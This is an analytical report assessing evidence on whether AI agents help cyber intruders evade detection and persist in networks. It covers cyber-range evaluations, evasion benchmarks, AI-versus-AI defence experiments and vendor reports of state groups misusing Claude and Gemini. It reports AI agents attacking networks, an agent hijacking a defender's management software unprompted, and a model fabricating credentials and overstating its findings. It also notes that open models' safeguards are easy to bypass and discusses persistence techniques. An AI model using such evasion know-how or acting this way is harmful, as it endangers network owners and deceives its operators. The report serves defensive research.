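The studies agree most on speed. The participants who finished in RAND's study, the novices in Meta's study and the AI teams in NeuroGrid were all faster with AI, though the difference was not significant in the RAND or Meta study. This fits the view that models make intrusions faster, not longer. However, a competition could hardly have shown that AI lengthens stays, because it measures how quickly people finish and gives them no reason to remain in a network.

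### A trial that would measure time undetected

A better trial would give people the same task in a monitored network and measure how long they went undetected. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders. IARPA (2025), a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, describes an experiment in which 20 skilled attackers received working credentials at the start and each spent two eight-hour days inside a simulated company network. The experiment studied attackers' behaviour and did not test AI, but it shows that researchers can already run part of such a trial with real people.

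If a trial gave all participants the same credentials at the start, AI help with breaking in would not affect the result. Organisers would then randomly assign participants within each skill level to use public sources alone, a chatbot or an agent. The task would have to require regular activity, such as copying newly created files from the network every day for five days, because otherwise the easiest way to remain undetected would be to do nothing.

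The same defenders would watch every copy of the network without knowing which intruders had AI. Ordinary office activity would have to run in the background, or everything the intruder did would stand out. The organisers would also need to mix the sessions with and without AI, because defenders improve with practice. If all the sessions without AI came first, that improvement would look like a failure of the AI.

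To measure persistence as well as dwell time, the organisers could restart the machines and change the passwords on the third day. They could also continue the trial after the first detection and let the defenders try to remove the intruder.

The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. If the chance of detection stays constant over time and the two groups are the same size, the number of detections needed for an 80% chance of finding a real effect is approximately:

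Detections needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the median time to detection with AI divided by the median without it. If AI doubles the time, r is 2 and the trial needs about 65 detections. Suppose the median is two days without AI and four days with it. Within five days, about 82% of the group without AI and 58% of the group with it would be detected, so 93 people would be enough. Adding a third group for agents would bring the total to about 140, fewer than the 157 in RAND's trial. If AI lengthens the time by only a quarter, comparing two groups would take about 800 people.

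However, the trial would need both participants and defenders for five days. The result would apply only to defenders as good as those in the trial, so the organisers would ideally repeat it with weaker monitoring. A five-day trial also can't reproduce a year-long stay in a ministry's network. It could show whether AI lowers the daily chance of detection at the start, when intruders are probably most exposed, but not whether an intruder would remain patient for months.

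The hardest part of such a trial may be keeping one group away from AI for a week. Researchers could instead give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which the evaluation organisation randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 for the same eight-hour programming task. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. The same design on a monitored network would show whether newer models help intruders avoid detection for longer than older ones do. It would not measure uplift over public sources, because everyone in the trial would have a model.

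## Whether AI agents go undetected in defended test networks

By June 2026, RAND's trial of model advice was a poor guide to what beginners could do with AI. Sperisen and colleagues tested Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, on the same challenges. It solved each one in under an hour, and the model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung.

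A beginner no longer has to carry out a chatbot's advice, and mainly needs to be able to install Claude Code to solve these challenges. But nobody was defending the target machines, so the agent didn't need to avoid detection.

In one RAND observation that bears on persistence, a model used progress that a different model had left on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents may do the same on real systems whose owners have only partly patched them or haven't fully resolved an earlier incident. If so, incomplete clean-up will become more dangerous, because the next intruder, or the same one returning, could cheaply find and reuse whatever the defenders missed.

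### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The Last Ones is the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

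The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have triggered alerts. The test may even favour agents that don't try to avoid detection, because each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and any tokens used on caution would have left fewer for the attack.

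Models soon did better. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May, up from three, though that rise could easily be chance. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that no model had passed that test before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges.

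In April the institute said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, partly fulfils that plan. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. So an agent had to find weaknesses that the builders didn't know they had left.

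The institute tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

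The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this range is very probably above 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol came out only in July, and the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models did what the institute calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before. This weakens the view that models add little to public tradecraft, because an agent that can do its own research isn't limited to what it has read. However, the research the institute describes was aimed at compromising the network, and the agents had no particular reason in Zero Energy to research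 how to stay hidden.

A setup mistake also made the test easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The institute says they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold. This is a serious problem for judging whether Astra can break into a company from outside, but it matters less for judging persistence, which concerns what happens after an intruder gets in. The institute plans to run the next version once from outside the network and once from a foothold to assess the two separately.

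The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with Astra. But according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute found that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an open model could match the November version of GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. Intruders could then use it with little restriction, because open models' safeguards are easy to bypass.

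### Who was watching Zero Energy

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but Thesis9 reports that no security team was monitoring the network and responding. The agents had to get past controls that could block actions automatically, but alerts that needed a person to act on them had no effect on the run. In the terms used here, Zero Energy was hardened but not defended. The agents' 23 successes therefore don't show whether they could have avoided detection or kept their access after a security team responded.

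OpenAI's own risk rating has the same limitation, because a model could meet the criteria while triggering alerts at every step. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and the institute says its results support that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the rating. The first concerns developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems. The second is that a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from beginning to end against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

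It's hard to guess what a security team would have changed, because that depends on whether an agent is noticeable by the day or by the action. Suppose that a team had been as good as the defenders in Mandiant's cases, with their median dwell time of 14 days. If an agent is exposed to detection x times as much during its run as an ordinary intruder is in 14 days, then:

Chance of finishing unnoticed = 0.5ˣ

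| Exposure during a 15.4-hour run | x | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The same per hour as an ordinary intruder's | 0.046 | 97% |
| The same in total as an ordinary intruder's in 14 days | 1 | 50% |
| Four times an ordinary intruder's in 14 days | 4 | 6% |

In the first row, the agent avoids detection almost entirely through speed. In the last row, it takes so many noticeable actions that speed hardly helps. The Zero Energy success rates are equally consistent with all three rows.

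The agents' experimental approach, which impressed the institute, may make them easier for a good security team to detect. Forming and testing hypotheses usually means being wrong many times before being right. Each failed experiment wastes a little time and money, and on a defended network it may also reveal the intruder.

But an agent doesn't have to run all its experiments on the target. The security company Irregular describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra, while looking for a flaw on a mobile phone, tried its exploit on its own test data before using it on the target. An intruder whose agent could rehearse on a private copy of a victim's software would take fewer, better-prepared actions on the real network. That would reduce n in the earlier calculation, and it might also reduce p if those actions failed less often.

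### What Irregular found about evasion

Irregular, which evaluates OpenAI's models in collaboration with the company, is unusual in scoring evasion separately from other hacking skills. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes 22 short tasks in three areas: attacking a simulated network, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for the newer model, along with new scores for GPT-5.6 Sol that are slightly lower than the first set.

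| Model | Network attack | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first assessment | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second assessment | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

In the second assessment, the network attack score rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while the evasion score rose from 51% to 52%. The change in evasion is too small to indicate a real difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol's own score differed by five points between the two assessments. The six-point rise in network attack isn't much larger than that variation.

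The improvement in attacking is clearer on Irregular's harder tests because models had more room to improve on them. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on long, multi-stage attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark of real software and hardware with no planted flaws, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion was unchanged, although it also had plenty of room to improve.

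GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, may have done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on some evasion tasks. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once, while Sol had solved all 22 at least once in the first assessment. Astra had perfect averages in the other two areas, so both of the tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. The difference could be chance, because a model that solves a task one time in ten will often fail every time in a handful of attempts.

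Models with very different abilities could also average 52%. One might have about an even chance at every evasion task, while another might almost always succeed at half of them and almost always fail at the rest. The second would be more useful to an intruder, who could choose victims whose security tools the model can reliably avoid rather than face about even odds with every victim.

An agent's chance of staying undetected falls with each task it has to complete during a long stay. If an intrusion required an agent to succeed at three such tasks, each with an independent 52% chance, it would get through undetected about 14% of the time. With five tasks, the figure would be about 4%. These numbers probably exaggerate the difficulty, because Irregular describes the tasks as medium or hard, and much of an intruder's daily upkeep may be easier to hide. Still, an agent that can complete an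 attack half the time can try again after a failure, but it may not get another chance once defenders have noticed it.

Evasion may have stayed flat because failures at it are hard to learn from. An agent can usually detect that an exploit has failed and try something else, but it may never learn that it triggered an alert, because alerts go to the defenders. Training on tasks with a clear right answer would then improve models' ability to attack sooner than their ability to hide. This explanation is speculative, but it suggests that evasion could improve quickly if someone trained a model with the alerts as feedback.

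Irregular also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had clear limitations in operational security and performed worse when tasks required quick decisions. An agent in a defended network would need both abilities once defenders started to respond. In Google DeepMind's tests of early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better at operational security than at exploiting flaws. Models now appear to be better at exploiting flaws than at operational security, but the two sets of tests are too different to measure the change.

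Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which appears to contradict the Zero Energy result, where the same model solved the institute's hardened network in every completed run. The most likely explanation is that Irregular and the institute use "hardened" to mean different things. Irregular's benchmark tests individual current products with their normal defences in place. A company network consists of many products that somebody has to configure and connect, so more can go wrong. The agents in Zero Energy also started with access they weren't supposed to have.

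### Agents against AI defenders

Two papers from 2026 used a second AI agent to defend the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without a defending one. The defender secured machines, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack. Only the defence changes, so the comparison measures the effect of defending a network, not how much AI helps an intruder.

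| Test network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags captured | None captured |
| 30 machines | All flags captured | None captured |
| Military, 16 machines | All 16 compromised | None compromised |
| Enterprise, 13 machines | 11 compromised | 45% fewer compromised, and progress three times as slow |

The results for the two smaller test networks are for the most effective defensive strategy the researchers tried. A competent defender clearly made a large difference across all four networks, but it isn't clear how much of that difference came from noticing the attacker. The defenders also hardened the machines, and on the smaller networks they finished the first round of hardening in 3 to 15 minutes. An agent that can't break in has no chance to show whether it can hide. A fairer test of hiding would have started the attacker with a foothold,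 against a defender that could watch and respond but not harden the network in advance.

The most useful result for persistence comes from a smaller defending model that customers can run on their own machines. On the enterprise network, it detected the attacker ten times as fast as the larger defender and removed malicious software that the larger model had left in place. But it never changed the network's passwords or other credentials, and it once locked itself out. The attacker still compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

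The smaller defender did better on dwell time because it detected the intruder much sooner. It still lost nearly the whole network because its response didn't remove the intruder's access. Human security teams can make the same mistake, as the Cisco intrusion described earlier showed, so an agent that scores poorly on evasion may still stay in a network after it's detected.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 further attacks, again with AI agents on both sides. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, told to imitate one of five well-known state-linked hacking groups. The researchers ran each imitation against two defending models on each of two networks. They counted an attack as a compromise if the attacker gained network-wide control or spread to at least three machines, and counted the network as defended if the attacker got no further than one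 machine.

All 10 attacks on an enterprise network succeeded, each compromising 2 to 12 machines, while all 10 attacks on a military network failed or ended in stalemate. The choice of group or defender did not change this pattern.

Each session lasted about six hours, with the defender starting 30 minutes before the attacker. On the enterprise network, the outcome was settled within two to three hours. On the military network, the attackers ran out of promising routes and went back to scanning the same systems repeatedly, which would probably have made them easier to notice.

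A split of ten to nothing is far too extreme to be chance, but it compares only two networks. They differed in size, layout and existing security, so the results can't show which of these differences protected the military network. The time limit may also have mattered. Balassone and colleagues mention that, in the earlier work, an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 cumulative hours to take over a military range and 4 hours for an enterprise one. The attackers in the 20 new runs had about five and a half hours. If the networks were similar to the earlier ones, the time limit alone could have produced much the same split.

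Six hours is much too short to test whether an agent can stay in a network for a long time. The researchers argue that longer sessions wouldn't have changed any outcome, because the attackers had either won or run out of ideas. That may be right for attackers who only want to take over machines. But one group the agent imitated was APT29, a Russian foreign intelligence unit that the researchers describe as ultra-stealthy. A real APT29 operator who met a strong defence might wait a week before doing anything else, and an agent that did the same in this experiment would have appeared to fail.

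In 8 of the 10 enterprise attacks, the agent took over the defender's own software for managing the network's machines and used it to control them. The groups' profiles contained no instruction to do this. An intruder with this access can be harder to remove, because the defender may be relying on the same software to find and repair the damage. However, gaining such strong access doesn't show that the agent went unnoticed.

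Both papers come largely from Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes the smaller defending model, and CYBER RANGES, which sells the kind of practice network used in the experiments. Both companies benefit if customers conclude that ordinary test networks are out of date and that AI attackers require AI defenders, but the researchers did report the failure of Alias Robotics' own model in some detail. The small number of networks is a larger weakness. Independent researchers would need to repeat the experiments on many more networks before anyone could say how often an AI defender succeeds.

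### What the records of an attack reveal

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes the Cyber Weapon Index, for which the consultancy Booz Allen had nine American and nine Chinese models attack a defended corporate network with working sensors. The models ran without the supporting software that agents normally have. Claude Mythos scored highest and took control of the network on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee credential. Three other models also gained full control, but only Mythos did so from outside the network without a credential.

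Half of each model's score depended on how far it got through the intrusion, and the other half on how well it found software flaws. Neither half rewarded stealth. But Booz Allen gave credit only for what it could prove from traffic records, security logs and intrusion-detection sensors, so every success in the index must have left some record. A defender who knew what to look for could have found that evidence, though a security team might not have noticed it in time.

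The test also shows how much scores can depend on the software around a model. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18, with 13 points to Mythos's 80. But Sonnet rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness, which connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. A better harness might raise evasion scores too, so Irregular's 52% is a poor guide to the most that GPT-6 Astra could achieve. Booz Allen published the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks, so it has a reason to stress how quickly weak models can become dangerous.

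### How far breaking in has outrun hiding

By the published measurements, AI agents have improved much more at breaking into networks than at staying undetected. Between April and November 2026, the best agents went from sometimes finishing an attack on a weak network to taking over a much harder one every time. Over roughly the same period, scores on Irregular's evasion tests barely changed across three successive OpenAI models.

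The evidence on how well AI agents attack is better than the evidence on how well they evade detection. Several organisations have measured attacking, on different kinds of networks and with models from different companies. One company produced all the evasion figures, using part of a set of 22 short tasks. Those figures are consistent with the British agency's observation that current attack frameworks are noisy, but a few new tasks or a better harness could change the results.

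The agents might also be noisy partly because of what their testers rewarded, rather than only because they are unable to be quiet. To find out whether they can be quiet, testers would have to penalize noise, for instance by ending the run when the defenders find the agent.

The difference between the two abilities also matters more for spies than for data thieves. A data thief who needs 15 hours can often do without much stealth, since the median dwell times reported by Mandiant and Sophos are both several times longer than that. For a spy, today's agents look more useful for getting in and gathering access quickly than for staying in the network for a long time, unless the victim's defenders are as careless about changing credentials as the smaller AI defender was.

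A first estimate of this for the strongest models might not require a new range. If the institute kept the security logs from Zero Energy, experienced defenders could read the records of the 23 successful runs in order, without knowing how each one ended, and mark where they would have intervened. If that point usually came in the first hour of a 15-hour run, the agents would have depended heavily on nobody watching. If the defenders often reached the end without seeing anything worrying, the case that agents can't yet hide would be much weaker. The logs couldn't show how an agent would react to being discovered, so this would test dwell time but not persistence.

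## What is known of real intruders who used models

Defenders may remove intruders they notice, so real intruders have a reason to avoid detection that agents in most test networks lack. Companies that sell AI models or cloud services can see part of what such intruders do, and several have published reports on it since 2024. The reports leave little doubt that some intruders use AI to hide and keep their access, but they contain much less evidence on whether the help works and almost none on how long anyone stayed.

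### What 832 banned accounts asked for

The broadest evidence comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's use of Claude to ATT&CK's tactics and techniques. Avoiding detection was the most common purpose, and moving through a network was among the rarest.

| Kind of help | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
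| Any form of defence evasion | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The 84.4% figure shows strong demand for help with hiding. But much of that help comes before a break-in, because most of these people used Claude to write malicious programs and disguise them. A well-disguised program may get past security software on the first day, but the intruder still has to avoid attracting attention afterwards.

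Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the study's 13,873 observations, or about 97. This share may understate how useful AI is to intruders once they are inside, because only someone who has already broken into a network needs help moving through it, and many of the 832 account holders may never have got that far. If only 10% did, the 54 who sought this help would be about two-thirds of those who could have used it. Others may have preferred to move through the network by hand, particularly given the weaker models of early 2025.

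Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the person appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much harm followed or could have followed. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. The researchers added them instead so that a worrying case would still stand out when one factor was missing or unclear.

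Suppose, to simplify, that each of the score's three parts is worth up to 33 points. Someone with plainly malicious aims gets 30 points for those aims, another 30 because the model helped them build working malware, and none for impact because they have no known victims. Adding the parts gives them 60 points, although they may never have broken into anything, whereas multiplying would give them zero. Adding makes sense if the score is meant to help decide which accounts to investigate first, but a high score is then no evidence of a successful intrusion, let alone a long one.

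The 54 accounts that sought help with lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique was as good a marker of a high-risk account. However, lateral movement is one of the activities the researchers weighted most heavily when scoring accounts, so part of that gap is probably due to the weighting.

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. With this many accounts, chance can't explain the rise, but they accept that better detection at Anthropic may have contributed. Claude also improved during the year. Because the score includes the model's contribution, the same person making the same request could have scored higher in the second half.

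Reporting the share of accounts above a fixed score can also make a moderate change look dramatic. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding about six points to every account's score would raise the share from 33% to 56%.

The kinds of request changed less. Requests for help finding which accounts exist on a system rose by 8.9%, and requests for help with automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Intruders do both after getting in. Requests for help with tool development fell by 12%. Several techniques for keeping access were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. They include using legitimate accounts and planting web shells, which are small programs on a web server that give an intruder a way back in.

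Technical skill correlated weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. This somewhat supports the view that models remove limits set by skill, but the study can't show whether the less skilled people got what they wanted.

### A campaign that passed its access on

GTG-1002 scored highest in the study, with the full 100 points. The name is Anthropic's label for a group that it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the group had confirmed success against about one target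 in six.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting a break-in or using stolen passwords to go further into a network. In one example, the model spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a victim's data and creating an account that would let the attackers return. A person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

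An agent created an extra account with little human effort, which is persistence in the technical sense. But an extra account is one of the simplest ways to keep access, and a careful administrator may notice it. Anthropic doesn't report how long the account lasted.

Anthropic found evidence suggesting that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations once it had collected the intelligence it wanted. The agent may therefore have done most of the breaking in, while other people maintained the access. Nobody outside the group knows whether those teams used AI, because Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. Its record of the campaign therefore has less detail about the period after the handover, which may matter more to the question of how long intruders stay.

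Anthropic also describes the group's system as keeping "persistent operational context", meaning notes carried over from one session to the next. These notes could help an intruder keep several intrusions going, though they don't themselves provide access to a network. An operator who returns to a victim after a week doesn't have to relearn the network, and a new team can pick up where the last one stopped. Skilled groups have always kept notes, so the saving is again mainly in labour.

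The model often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic treats these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because people had to check the results.

Checking that has to happen on the victim's systems can expose an intruder as well as waste time. Suppose an agent needs 20 working logins and each one it tries has a 2% chance of alerting the defenders. If all of its logins are real, it has about a 67% chance of remaining unnoticed. If a third of them are false, it must try 30 to find 20 that work, and the chance falls to about 55%. Failed logins are probably also more conspicuous, which would make the difference larger. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones this group used, so the 2025 error rate may be a poor guide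 to present intruders.

Critics outside Anthropic complained that the report contained no technical traces that other defenders could use to check its account or search their own networks for the group. They also asked what the 80 to 90% measured. Anthropic bases the figure partly on the number and pace of requests, and at its busiest the system carried out several operations a second. A machine working at that rate will account for most of the actions in almost any intrusion, even if people make every important decision.

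Another criticism was that the attackers were capable but not exceptional, since they relied mostly on open-source tools and worked noisily. It also seemed odd that a state group that valued secrecy would run its operations through an American company that could watch them. These objections don't show that Anthropic got the main facts wrong, but they make the campaign a weak example of AI helping intruders hide, since the group was fast and ambitious but doesn't appear to have been especially quiet.

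### A Russian group that automated its upkeep

Better evidence about persistence comes from GTG-20006, a group Anthropic described in September 2026. Anthropic considers its activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, the Russian intelligence unit that Balassone and colleagues had an agent imitate for six hours. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks.

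Anthropic lists "maintaining access" among the group's uses of AI. The group automated adding devices it controlled to victims' online accounts, so that those devices would look like part of the organisation. It also used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens, which typically expire. A spy renewing tokens by hand for dozens of compromised mailboxes could easily miss one and lose access to that mailbox.

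People who hold the second view expect AI to take over this kind of routine labour. It needs no new technique or great intelligence. Once the scheduled job exists, much of the work doesn't need a model, because an ordinary program can renew a token. The model may have helped by writing and adjusting such programs quickly, which skilled developers at an intelligence service could have done anyway.

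Evidence from outside Anthropic partly confirms the earlier account of the group automatically rebuilding detected malware. ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malicious software, received five builds of one of the group's programs in 25 days, but it says its data can't show whether AI produced them.

The malware had five builds in 25 days, which suggests that replacement was quick, but they fell into only two variants of the underlying code. A defender who could recognise the code's structure would have needed only two fingerprints, instead of the five needed to match individual files. ReversingLabs had also identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report, so at least one company could recognise it despite the rebuilding.

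The group also used AI to acquire and set up much of its infrastructure, including the domains and servers for its phishing. This counts against Splunk's expectation that such work will still need human attention. According to Anthropic, people stepped in mainly to refine the automated processes.

There is now fairly good evidence that a capable espionage group can make R, the time it takes to replace a lost tool, very short. The earlier calculation showed that a short R lengthens a stay only if it also makes defenders less likely to remove the intruder completely. Anthropic doesn't describe a victim that discovered the group, tried to remove it and failed because a rebuilt tool was ready, and it doesn't give a dwell time for any victim.

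Many of the group's known successes also had little to do with rebuilt malware. It took mail from at least eight organisations through their online accounts, often needing only a valid token. It probably kept its access there more through the devices it had added and the tokens it kept renewing than through the malware.

Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on the operation in which the group targeted hotel Wi-Fi providers and sent malware to guests' devices. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Microsoft linked the activity to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. This is useful corroboration because two companies that observed the operation from different positions agree on who was behind it. Their agreement doesn't cover what AI contributed, and the evidence for that is Anthropic's record of the group's requests.

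### Access meant to outlast a clean-up

The case closest to the definition of persistence involves a single French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029. In spring 2026, the hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets.

At one victim, the hacktivist planted a hidden backdoor and tampered with the backups. Anthropic presumes the purpose was persistence, because restoring the website from those backups would let the intruder back in. Unlike the Russian group's quick replacements, this could let the intruder return after the defenders believed they had finished cleaning up.

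Anthropic doesn't report whether the victim ever restored the backups, so we don't know if the plan worked. We also don't know whose idea it was. If Claude suggested it to someone who wouldn't have thought of it, then Claude helped the hacktivist persist. But backups were an obvious target before language models existed, so the hacktivist may already have had the plan and used Claude only to write the code, which would have saved some time.

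Anthropic writes that AI has turned "low-level 'hacktivists' into advanced persistent threats". The case it describes is stronger evidence for "advanced" than for "persistent". The campaign ran for about a month and reached many organisations, but Anthropic doesn't show that the hacktivist stayed in any of them for long.

The Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduate members used AI to search for flaws in network devices and for sustained research into a major security product, of a kind that organisations install to detect intruders. The group found several previously unknown flaws in the product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Such flaws could help intruders stay longer inside a network.

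A flaw in a detection product may not help an intruder hide, but if one of these flaws lets an intruder keep the product from detecting them, it could lower p, the chance that defenders notice an action, on every network that depends on the product. That would help the intruder more than disguising one program better, and it would last until the manufacturer fixed the flaw. Anthropic reports attempts to use the group's other exploits against government network devices, but doesn't report any use of these flaws to stay hidden from a victim.

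### An intruder who moved on

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against AI lengthening intruders' stays. It describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The intruder got in through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, and didn't need any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

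AWS rates the intruder's own technical ability as low to medium. This person or group used at least two commercial AI services to build a set of tools that would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. At several organisations, they moved on from the firewall and took the complete database of account credentials. They also targeted backups, possibly to prepare for ransomware.

When the intruder met better defences, AWS writes, they "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting". AWS uses "persisting" in its everyday sense, but an intruder who gives up on a network also loses any chance of staying in it. AWS rates the intrusions as shallow.

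The intruder's notes record repeated failures, some because a victim had installed the relevant updates or closed off a service. For one victim they had already broken into, they finally concluded that the key systems were well protected and offered no way in. The AI's plans were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the intruder couldn't work out why an attack had failed or find another approach.

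Most of these obstacles are features of a hardened network, rather than one where security staff detect and respond to intruders. AWS also mentions "more sophisticated defensive measures", which may include monitoring, but the failures it describes in detail happened because the intruder found no weakness to exploit. The case is therefore good evidence that basic security stopped an AI-assisted beginner from going further, but weaker evidence about whether that beginner could have stayed hidden from people who were looking.

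The intruder may also have left because easier victims were available. They broke into more than 600 firewalls in 39 days, or about 15 a day, so in a week spent on one difficult victim they could have missed about 100 easier ones. AI makes new victims easier to break into, which makes it less worthwhile to struggle for access to the present one. This applies mainly to criminals who don't care whom they rob, because a spy who wants a particular ministry's files can't get them from other victims.

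Campaign length is often confused with dwell time. The 39 days are the period in which the intruder was breaking into firewalls around the world, not the time spent inside any one network. A campaign of that length could involve 600 networks with a dwell time of only an hour in each. The hacktivist's month, and any figure for how long an automated attack system kept running, also don't show dwell time by themselves.

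The intruder AWS described used models available at the start of 2026. Judging by the UK institute's tests, later models have improved most at adapting to unfamiliar networks, which is where this intruder failed. A person with the same skills and a current agent might well get further into a hardened network. It is less certain that they would stay, since they would still have little reason to prefer a difficult victim to an easy one.

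### What Google and OpenAI have seen

Google can see misuse of its Gemini models and, through Mandiant, investigates real intrusions, so it is better placed than most companies to connect the two. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-backed groups used Gemini to research targets and known flaws, to help with coding, and to get help after they had broken in. Google had not yet seen any of them achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

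One China-linked group used Gemini on several days each week to fix its code, do research and develop tools for its intrusions. That suggests the group found the model useful. But we would expect frequent use under all three views, since a group might use a model that often to stay longer, to attack more victims or to finish its work earlier.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen a suspected China-linked group use AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents looked for weaknesses and checked them with little human oversight. They did more than give advice, but this work concerns getting into a network rather than staying inside one.

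The May report also describes malware that Google links to suspected Russian groups, which used it against Ukrainian organisations. The malware contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage. One of these programs made the same irrelevant check 32 times. The padding might mislead a tool that judges a program by its general appearance, but that much repetition could also make the program easier to recognise. The camouflage does not disguise what the program does once it runs.

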